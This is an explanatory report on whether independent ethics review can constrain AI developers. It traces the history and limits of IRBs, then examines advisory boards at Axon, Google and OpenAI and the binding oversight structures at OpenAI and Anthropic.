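# Whether independent ethics review can constrain AI developers

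## What independent ethics review is and when it constrains a developer

Independent ethics review is the judgment of a research project or product by people who do not answer to those running it. It is best established in medicine. In the United States, a scientist who wants to try a new drug on volunteers must first get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that can reject the study. Many other countries call the same institution a research ethics committee. Some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have set up their own boards, some let outsiders test their systems, and some must obey new laws, but most AI systems do not need approval from a committee with an IRB's powers before release.

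People who design ethics review for AI companies borrow from the system used in medicine. That system's legal limits explain why it mostly doesn't cover AI.

### How review became compulsory in medicine

In 1932 the U.S. Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began recording the natural course of syphilis in a study of 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to the men.

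The study ran until 1972, when the Associated Press published a story about it. A senior health official then appointed an advisory panel, which judged the study "ethically unjustified" and in October advised stopping it. The panel could only make recommendations, but its advice led the official to announce the end of the forty-year study a month later. The same advice would probably not have worked as fast without the newspaper story.

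Congress responded with the National Research Act, *Public Law 93-348* (1974), which required any organisation applying for a federal health grant or contract for biomedical or behavioral research on human subjects to show that it had established an IRB. The present U.S. Code, under *Institutional review boards; ethics guidance program*, keeps this condition and extends it to cooperative agreements. The act also created a national commission of eleven members, at most five of whom could have experience of research on human subjects. Congress recognised that some research fell outside the health secretary's regulation, and it asked the commission to find out whether subjects of that research needed protection as well.

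The commission set out three principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979), each with a practical application. Respect for persons leads to informed consent. Beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and increase benefit, leads to an assessment of risks against benefits. Justice leads to fair selection of subjects, and on this point the commission cited Tuskegee, where researchers had used poor rural Black men to study a disease that was not confined to them. The commission also distinguished research, which is meant to produce generalizable knowledge, from practice, which is meant only to benefit a particular patient. It wanted any activity with an element of research to be reviewed.

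The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rewrote their regulations on this basis in 1981. In 1991, 15 federal departments and agencies adopted the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, or Common Rule, in identical words. HHS now lists 20 agencies that follow the revised version or intend to. FDA has separate but similar rules.

### How an IRB reaches a decision

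The investigator sends the board a protocol, the written plan of the study, before enrolling anyone. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the board to have at least five members. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific ones, and at least one must have no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may supply information about it but may not take part in the review.

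The board must meet to review a study with more than minimal risk, and a majority of the members present must vote to approve it. To approve it, they must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. They also look at how the researchers will choose subjects, obtain consent, monitor safety and protect privacy. The board can approve the study, require changes or disapprove it. If it disapproves the study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator reply. For some low-risk studies, one experienced member can approve the study or ask for changes alone, but only the full board can disapprove it.

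After approving a study, the board reviews it at least once a year if it is riskier, and can send someone to observe the research. The board can also suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may not approve a study that the board has refused, though they may turn down one that it has approved. The board's power is fully binding, meaning that it can stop, delay or change a decision and management must obey.

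Four of the five members can be colleagues of the investigator, so a university's IRB is independent of the investigator but not of the university. Most boards are of this type. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) put the total at about 2,300 boards under some 1,800 organisations. Other boards are not affiliated with any organisation that conducts or sponsors research, and the share of investigational drug studies they reviewed rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021.

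The distinction matters more for an AI company than for a university. A company has a much larger stake in its main product than a university has in most of its professors' results. When the product belongs to the whole company, "those running it" include the chief executive, to whom a committee of employees answers.

### Why most AI development falls outside the system

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it normally doesn't apply to a company that trains a model with its investors' money. GAO notes that HHS's oversight office supervises only HHS-supported studies and institutions that apply the rule voluntarily. FDA's rules are an exception because they depend on the product being tested, regardless of who funds the research. A company that tests AI software on patients would need IRB review if FDA regulated the software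 as a medical device.

Most AI work would fall outside the rule even with federal funding, because the rule covers only research with human subjects. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Much of the data behind AI models is text and images from the public internet, and the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available. According to Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, university boards such as Stanford's do not review a study whose topic is an algorithm rather than human behavior, because it does not count as human-subjects research.

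Some AI work involves people directly, above all the crowdworkers whom developers pay online to label data or judge a model's answers. These workers are human subjects if the data and the analysis are about them, as when a researcher studies how they judge answers rather than the answers themselves. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, found that few machine-learning papers with crowdworkers mention an IRB. They also found a loophole that lets one team collect data from the workers without analysing it and another analyse the data, with names removed, without dealing with the workers. Neither team then meets the definition of human subjects research, although together they have done what the rule was meant to cover.

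A company that says it is only developing products may still be doing research under the rule, which defines research by its aim of contributing to generalizable knowledge. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) points out that many AI companies profess aims wider than improving their products, such as building safe systems that benefit humanity.

The most fundamental limit is on what a board may consider when it reviews a study. Under the HHS text of the Common Rule, a board should not consider the possible "long-range effects" of applying a study's findings. In an experiment on whether a chatbot can change volunteers' political opinions, the board would weigh the effect on the volunteers, but not what a government might later do to millions of people with the same method. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish risks to human subjects from risks to human society, and *Institutionalising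 Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) likewise describes IRBs as concerned with direct effects on subjects and much less with later applications.

Extending the current Common Rule to private companies would therefore achieve rather little. A reviewer of AI needs a remit that includes people who never took part in any study. Copying the regulated model too closely may also be a mistake. Bernstein and colleagues saw some advantage in working outside it, because they could change their procedure as they learned, whereas complex regulation can turn review into something done only for appearance. But a reviewer outside that model does not get its power from the law, so somebody else has to supply it.

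### Who reviews an AI developer

The ethics bodies that AI companies have announced have most often been advisory boards, whose recommendations the company may ignore. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists what such a board might do, from commenting on research priorities and planned releases to commissioning outside audits and hearing from whistleblowers, but notes that it usually cannot force the company's directors to do anything. A company can give an ethics board more power, for example by setting it up as a separate legal entity and agreeing by contract to obey it.

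A committee of directors starts from a stronger position because directors oversee the company's risks and can replace its senior executives. But many of them work part-time and learn about the company from the managers they are supposed to supervise, and their legal duty is to the company.

An outside trust is a separate body with defined rights over the company, such as the right to elect some of its directors. It influences any particular product indirectly, because the trustees choose the people who decide about releases.

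At Stanford, one AI grant program withheld money until applicants had completed an ethics review by faculty from several disciplines, though the program still made the final decision. A company that pays for its own research has no grant to lose, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that industry could require review before granting other scarce resources, such as permission to hire.

External auditors and government testers do a different job from ethics reviewers. An auditor checks that the controls a developer claims to have exist and work, but a product can pass that check even if it should not exist. A government tester examines the model itself, often before release, for abilities that could cause serious harm. Both produce evidence, but someone else may have to decide what to do with it. The effect of a tester's finding depends on the law behind the test and on who has the power to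 act.

### When review changes what a developer does

Independent ethics review constrains a developer when it changes what the developer does. Nobody can directly observe what the developer would have done without the review, so the best substitutes are documents that predate it, such as a release plan, a budget, or a list of known faults with dates for fixing them. If the final product matches the old plan, the review probably changed little, even if it involved many meetings.

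Counting a board's verdicts is a poor way to judge whether it constrains a developer. A board that approves everything may still constrain the developer, because engineers drop their worst ideas before submitting them. If the company accepts every recommendation, the board may be recommending what the company had already decided to do. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the ethics board to do it, so a weak board could leave a product less safe than having no board.

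To constrain a developer, a reviewer needs authority over the decision, which should be set out in a law, charter or contract. The reviewer also needs information that the project's managers have not filtered. The review must happen early enough to change the project, and the developer must face consequences for ignoring the verdict, whether financial loss, legal liability or public embarrassment. Such consequences can partly make up for a lack of authority, as they probably did in 1972.

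On paper, an IRB meets all four conditions. Officials cannot overturn its refusal, it sees the protocol and can observe the work, it decides before the first subject enrols, and an institution that seriously breaks the rules can lose federal support. In practice that penalty is less certain, because somebody has to notice the breach. HHS's office told GAO that it aims for three or four routine inspections a year, while FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. Neither agency had measured whether the boards protect people.

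A hypothetical case shows how the conditions apply to AI. A company plans to release a program on 1 June that scores applicants for rented flats. It pays an outside panel for advice and on 20 May sends it a summary written by the product team. The panel finds that applicants from poor districts may get unfairly low scores. It advises the company to delay the release and to tell landlords to check low scores by hand. The company releases the program on 1 June with a notice telling landlords to do this, and the panel reports that the company took half its advice. But the company's lawyers had already drafted the notice in April, so the panel did not constrain the company at all. The panel had no authority and saw only the product team's summary. Twelve days were too few to rebuild anything, and the company could ignore the panel's confidential advice without consequence.

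Now suppose that the panel could test the program itself from March, that a contract forbade release without the panel's consent, and that the largest customer could cancel its order if the company broke that contract. The panel refuses consent in April. The engineers rebuild the scoring, and the program comes out on 10 August. The February plan did not include this rebuilding, so the review changed the program and delayed its release by ten weeks. Without the access in March, the panel could still have blocked the release but would have had little reason to do so. The Common Rule would not have helped in either version, because the money was private and the applicants were not research subjects.

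### Review and self-restraint

Developers also restrain themselves. A chief executive may order a pause, which is a temporary halt to research, training or release. Many companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Such restraint may be sincere, and it can matter more to the public than anything a review board does. It is still not independent review, because the people running the project decide when to stop and can decide to start again.

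Self-restraint and independent review overlap when a company voluntarily gives an outsider power over its later decisions. The company restrains itself by setting up the arrangement, and if the outsider later refuses something management wants to do, that refusal is independent review as long as management cannot dismiss the reviewer or rewrite the arrangement before the refusal takes effect.

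## Boards that can only advise

An advisory board can constrain a company only if it persuades the managers, or if ignoring its advice would be worse for them than following it. Axon, Google and OpenAI have appointed advisory boards. Press reports and the companies' own documents give dates for most of the main decisions.

### Axon and face recognition

Axon makes the Taser, an electroshock weapon, and is the main supplier of body cameras to police in the United States. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts in AI, privacy, policing and civil liberties. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains that the board's job was to advise the company, not to approve its products. The terms were otherwise generous. Each member could take $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. The board put written questions to Axon's engineers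 and, by its own account, always got the information it asked for. In return, the members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss products that were public, but not those still in development or those Axon had dropped.

Most of the civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates whom Axon invited refused to join, some partly because of these agreements. In an open letter of 26 April 2018, posted by the digital-rights group EFF (2018), critics urged the board to declare some products unethical under any conditions, starting with software that recognises faces in live video from body cameras.

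The board took a softer line. On 27 June 2019 it published its conclusion that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The members wrote that Axon should not deploy it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. They postponed the question of whether it could ever be justified. They also asked Axon to commit to not developing products that identify people by matching their faces against a database. Axon agreed the same day, according to *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) by the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff.

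The advice seems to have worked, but Axon gave up very little by taking it. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, had told investors on an August 2018 earnings call that the technology was not yet accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon also told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. California legislators were already considering a ban on the technology in body cameras, as the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* pointed out. But Axon may have wanted to keep the option open, since it had filed three patent applications in the field, according to Biometric Update's *Axon says facial biometric software for police body and vehicle cameras*. The board probably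 did not stop a launch, but it did get a conditional public promise, which is harder to drop quietly than Smith's statement to investors.

Smith never gave up the idea. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* quotes him telling Wired in 2019 that time would solve the problems with accuracy and bias, and Axon continued its laboratory research. On 2 December 2025 the company and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face-recognition body cameras. Up to 50 officers would wear them for the rest of the month, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that the watch list held 6,341 people with safety flags and 724 with warrants for serious crimes. Officers on patrol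 got no alerts, and trained colleagues checked the matches later.

Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial early-stage research rather than a launch, and wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate. The board had also made equal performance across races a condition, and Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, asked the company to disclose its evaluations. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the technology now meets the board's 2019 conditions.

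Alberta's privacy commissioner, who had a formal role in the matter, failed to delay the trial either. She received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement and said that the police needed her approval before starting, but they disagreed (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). She was still reviewing the project in April 2026, although the city's police commission had no objections, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). By then, journalists had obtained internal documents that mentioned a "critical fault" in the system and a possible extension of the trial (CBC News, *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition*, 2026).

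### Axon and the Taser drone

Most of the board's members resigned in 2022 over a different product, so the board that had set the conditions for face recognition was no longer there to check that Axon met them. Axon had told the board in 2021 about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones. After considering it for more than a year, the board voted 8 to 4 in May 2022 against even a narrow pilot study, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In case Axon went ahead anyway, the board also set out the controls that a responsible pilot would need.

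Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings and station them in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras around them. The board had never considered this use. Friedman told The Markup that he had begged Smith to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith denied that he was exploiting the killings and argued that the idea belonged in the public debate on school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

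The order of events over the next four days affects how much credit the board deserves. On Friday 3 June, as Input later noted, unnamed sources told NBC News that many members might resign. Smith paused the project on Sunday, three days after his announcement, according to The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*. On Monday nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had also broken its commitment to consult them.

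The resignations therefore cannot have caused the pause, although the threat of them may have. Public reaction alone may have been enough. Smith said the company needed to find out whether it could address the public's concerns. The board's vote clearly did not cause the pause, since Smith announced a much larger plan a few weeks after it.

The pause did not end the project. In April 2023 Axon wrote on its website that it still saw long-term opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. In September a spokesman told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in research and development and not for sale. Axon had meanwhile appointed a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents. The Markup found no public reports by the new council, and found that the old board's reports were no longer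 on Axon's website.

### Google's external council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council ended before it could disagree with the company. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced it on 26 March 2019. Its eight members, including a philosopher, an economist and several AI researchers, would review projects and report any that broke the company's AI principles. Walker said that the council would have no veto but that its reports "will help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

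Two appointments to the council drew immediate objections. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google employees had recently protested against Google's work on drone footage for the U.S. Air Force. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics objected to her views on gay and transgender people. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove James. Google dissolved the council after little more than a week, before it had reviewed any projects.

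The council never gave any advice, so nobody can know whether Google would have followed it. Google could end the council without anyone's consent, and employees, who had no formal role in it, influenced the outcome more than its members did. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected experts' suggestions on what to do differently. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change products that develop so fast. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human-rights group, wanted any successor to have the authority to refuse projects. That authority might have made the council more useful, but it would not have saved it, because the dispute was over its membership.

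### OpenAI's erotic mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of specialists in mental health, child development and human-computer interaction. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remained responsible for its own decisions. A committee of OpenAI's directors has power over releases, but the council does not.

Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned the company's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" and compared the plan to age limits on films (Fortune, 2025).

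OpenAI planned to launch erotica in ChatGPT in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed its advisory council, whose members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the material. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming a strong bond with ChatGPT, warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

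In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on other products first. It told the Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults but needed more time to get the product right. Futurism took the Journal's report to mean that the launch was about a month away. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. There was still no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

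The council's vote cannot have caused the first delay, because the December launch date had passed before the January meeting. The vote also did not immediately change the plan, since OpenAI still intended to launch in March.

Faulty age checks explain the delays better. OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age, and at one point it misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so the software could have let in about 12 million of them. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company did not need an ethics council to notice either fault. But both were reasons to wait for a better version, and OpenAI shelved the product instead.

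OpenAI probably shelved the product more for financial and strategic reasons than because of its advisers. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web thought this objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was also moving resources to robotics and software agents, and it announced the end of Sora, its video generator, that same week. A minor consumer product would have been at risk then whatever the advisers thought.

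Some employees had also doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and others had warned of compulsive use. The head of product policy lost her job soon after raising concerns, according to TechRadar. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to her concerns, and she disputes the reason it gave. The company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, so it also had a financial reason to take any warning about suicide seriously.

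The best evidence for the council's influence is OpenAI's promise of a long study of emotional attachment, which was the council's main worry. Faulty age checks and an impatient investor would not explain the need for that study. But staff had raised similar concerns, and a company that drops a product for commercial reasons may prefer to give a more principled reason. The council probably strengthened the case for stopping, and may have affected what OpenAI will want to know before it tries again. It does not deserve credit for the decision itself, because OpenAI would probably have launched the product over its advisers' unanimous objection if the age checks had worked in January.

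### What advisers can do after a refusal

Advisers whom the company has overruled can still publish their view, resign or talk to the press. Publication is the most orderly option, and Axon's board used it well in 2019, when it asked the company to respond publicly to its report. But a company that controls what is confidential also controls when its advisers can publish. In 2022 the board had only begun to write a public report on the drone pilot when Smith made his announcement, and the former members did not release theirs until 24 January 2023, according to the Policing Project (2023). The public learned of the OpenAI council's opposition from a newspaper in March, about two months after the meeting. Advisers negotiating terms should therefore ask for the right to publish by a fixed date, whether or not the product has been released.

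Members of an advisory board have more influence when they threaten to resign than after they do. When the nine members left Axon, they lost what they had called an "unparalleled view" of the products that police suppliers were planning, and the chance to warn legislators early. The company could then choose advisers it found easier to work with. A resignation can still help other people put pressure on the company. The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder, proposed that the company stop developing the drones, and cited Axon's failure to consult the board.

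Press attention works fastest, because it reaches customers, investors and employees at once. But it fades, and Axon was talking about armed robots again within a year. It also favours whatever is easiest to repeat. The phrase "sexy suicide coach" made headlines, which careful findings about error rates seldom do. Nor does the amount of coverage show how good a board's advice is, since Google's council attracted plenty of coverage without giving any advice.

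### Ethics washing and unseen advice

Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses an ethics board to look responsible without letting it affect the business. After Google dissolved its council, the philosopher Evan Selinger warned that a board without real powers and public accountability could contribute to this. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that outsiders cannot tell whether a board gives moral guidance or merely approves what the company does unless companies disclose how they choose members and what they may do. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, concluded that ethics needs law as a backstop because commercial interests easily override nonbinding advice.

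Axon's later conduct gives this charge some support, whatever the company intended in 2018. In his 2025 post on the Edmonton trial, Smith presented the 2019 pause as evidence that Axon was the right company to explore face recognition. He mentioned insights from the new council, which an Axon executive headed, but not the board that had recommended the pause.

Defenders of advisory boards, including Axon's board in 2019, reply that the best advice is early and private, so the public never sees its effect. If a company consults its advisers before it designs a product, they can suggest changes that are still easy to make, or persuade it to drop the product. Axon's board members believed that they had already changed both what the company developed and how. But their non-disclosure agreements covered the products that Axon dropped, so they could not describe their greatest successes for anyone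 to check.

Some examples of advisers' influence did become public. The nine members said in their resignation statement that their influence had led Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. By then they had no reason to flatter the company, though they did have four years of their own work to justify. By its own account, OpenAI consulted individual experts about parental controls for ChatGPT before they joined its council, and they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to word the alerts to parents, but the company had already chosen to build the controls.

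Private advice can evidently improve a product the company already wants to make. There is much less evidence that it can stop a product, and the social-media tool is the only named example among these three companies. A board could provide stronger evidence by recording what the company plans before each consultation and what it does afterwards, then publishing the record after an agreed number of years. Axon's agreements would have kept every dropped product out of such a record.

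## Reviewers with power to stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can give outsiders binding power under existing law. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. The company can let people who own none of its shares elect directors, or it can adopt a rule that lets a committee block a product. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried these methods. Both companies build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At OpenAI, an approval by the reviewers was skipped, and their dismissal of the chief executive was reversed. The powers of Anthropic's reviewers have not yet been tested publicly.

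### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022, months before the public launch of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version on some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

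OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

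On paper, the joint board had a power of approval like an IRB's. But a university that ignores its IRB can lose federal money, while neither Microsoft nor OpenAI is known to have suffered any penalty. The rule also did not physically stop anyone from switching the model on. A company could enforce such a rule by having the engineers who control its servers refuse to serve a new model to the public until they have the reviewers' written approval. Someone could still evade this check deliberately, but it would prevent a release where staff simply forgot to seek approval.

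### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Toner, technology executive Adam D'Angelo and entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

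On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples. Over the weekend, investors and staff pressed the directors to take him back. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would run a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who came. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

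WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in 2024 that the directors who dismissed Altman had acted within their discretion, although his conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that they had dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's products.

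Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that chief executive Sam Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety approvals cannot judge whether a model is safe to release. The board removed Altman but did not stop any product, so his removal is weak evidence about what would happen if a board simply refused to release a model.

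Altman's dismissal is better evidence of how much power a legal right gives directors when the staff oppose its use. OpenAI's directors could dismiss him, but they could not make 700 people work for his successor. Axon's advisers had little leverage when they resigned, because Axon could make its products without them. OpenAI could not make anything without its researchers, and Microsoft's offer meant that they could leave without losing their income. Many also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The directors weakened their position further by giving only one vague sentence of explanation, which gave employees little reason to risk their salaries or oppose a popular chief executive.

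There are few similar cases. Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that had let the guardians of a mission override investors in a for-profit structure. The outcome at OpenAI might discourage any board from dismissing its chief executive, since Altman returned in a stronger position and the directors most willing to oppose him left. But the right to dismiss a chief executive they distrust is worth very little to directors if they can never use it because the staff might object. It would be more useful to conclude that a board should prepare by putting its evidence in writing, finding a successor the staff respect, and getting some idea of how the main investor will immediately react.

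A board might also do better with a smaller power, such as delaying a release. Few employees would resign over a three-week delay to fix a fault in a model. OpenAI has since created a committee that can delay releases.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, with Altman as a member, initially to make recommendations to the full board. After a 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent body of the board, and Altman stepped down from it. Zico Kolter, head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other three members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of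 major models, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for the most dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the committee then oversees the leadership's decision. Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough.

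This order gives the committee a veto, which is weaker than an IRB's power of approval. A study cannot start until the IRB approves it, but OpenAI can release a model unless the committee objects. The committee has to notice a problem and object before the launch, against managers who have already decided that the model is ready. If its members are too busy or badly informed to do this, the release goes ahead, whereas an IRB in the same position would delay the study.

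In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had spent about a year reviewing the plan. In return for their agreement, OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations in decisions about them. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. Under the memorandum with California, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

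Without that last clause, managers could answer any objection by pointing to a passed test. Otherwise the agreements changed less than the publicity around them suggested. Kolter told the Associated Press that they mostly confirmed the authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). But they made that authority harder to remove. In 2024 it rested on an announcement that OpenAI could have revised with another announcement, but after October 2025 the company would have to break a signed commitment to a state attorney general.

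The memorandum also allows the chair, Kolter, who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, to attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Most of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions, joined the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

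Four or five part-time directors can't examine a frontier model themselves. They depend on evaluations that OpenAI's staff design, run and summarise, although the committee also meets the safety and security teams, not necessarily through the chief executive. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. The committee might gain more independence from one analyst who works only for it and can rerun tests that give odd results than from another eminent member.

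Kolter said that the committee's remit covers everything from biological weapons to the effects of chatbots on users' mental health, so it could presumably have ruled on the erotic mode that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers opposed. The *Preparedness Framework* is much narrower. It counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The committee also has authority over smaller harms, but the framework gives it no threshold to cite for them, which makes its objections easier for managers to dispute.

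Power over the rules may matter as much as power over a release. The 2025 framework's Critical level covers capabilities that create a new kind of threat. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so whoever decides what counts as adequate decides how long the stop lasts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level and would need stronger safeguards for release.

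It is unclear whether the committee must approve changes to OpenAI's safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would approve a new framework for model launches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, states only that managers will present material updates to the committee "for oversight". The committee may well approve the company's main safety rules and only oversee updates to this document. But if managers can change the rules for all models without the committee's approval, its power to block a single model constrains the company less than it appears to.

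*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-review article on the 2023 crisis, considers making a board committee on security and safety mandatory for AI startups. Requiring a committee would not settle whether management needs its consent or only has to hear its objections.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company gave outsiders power over its board but not over its models. It is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors put safety before profit. Brian Israel, a lawyer at the company, told TIME that this status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Nobody can sue on the public's behalf to make the directors put safety first.

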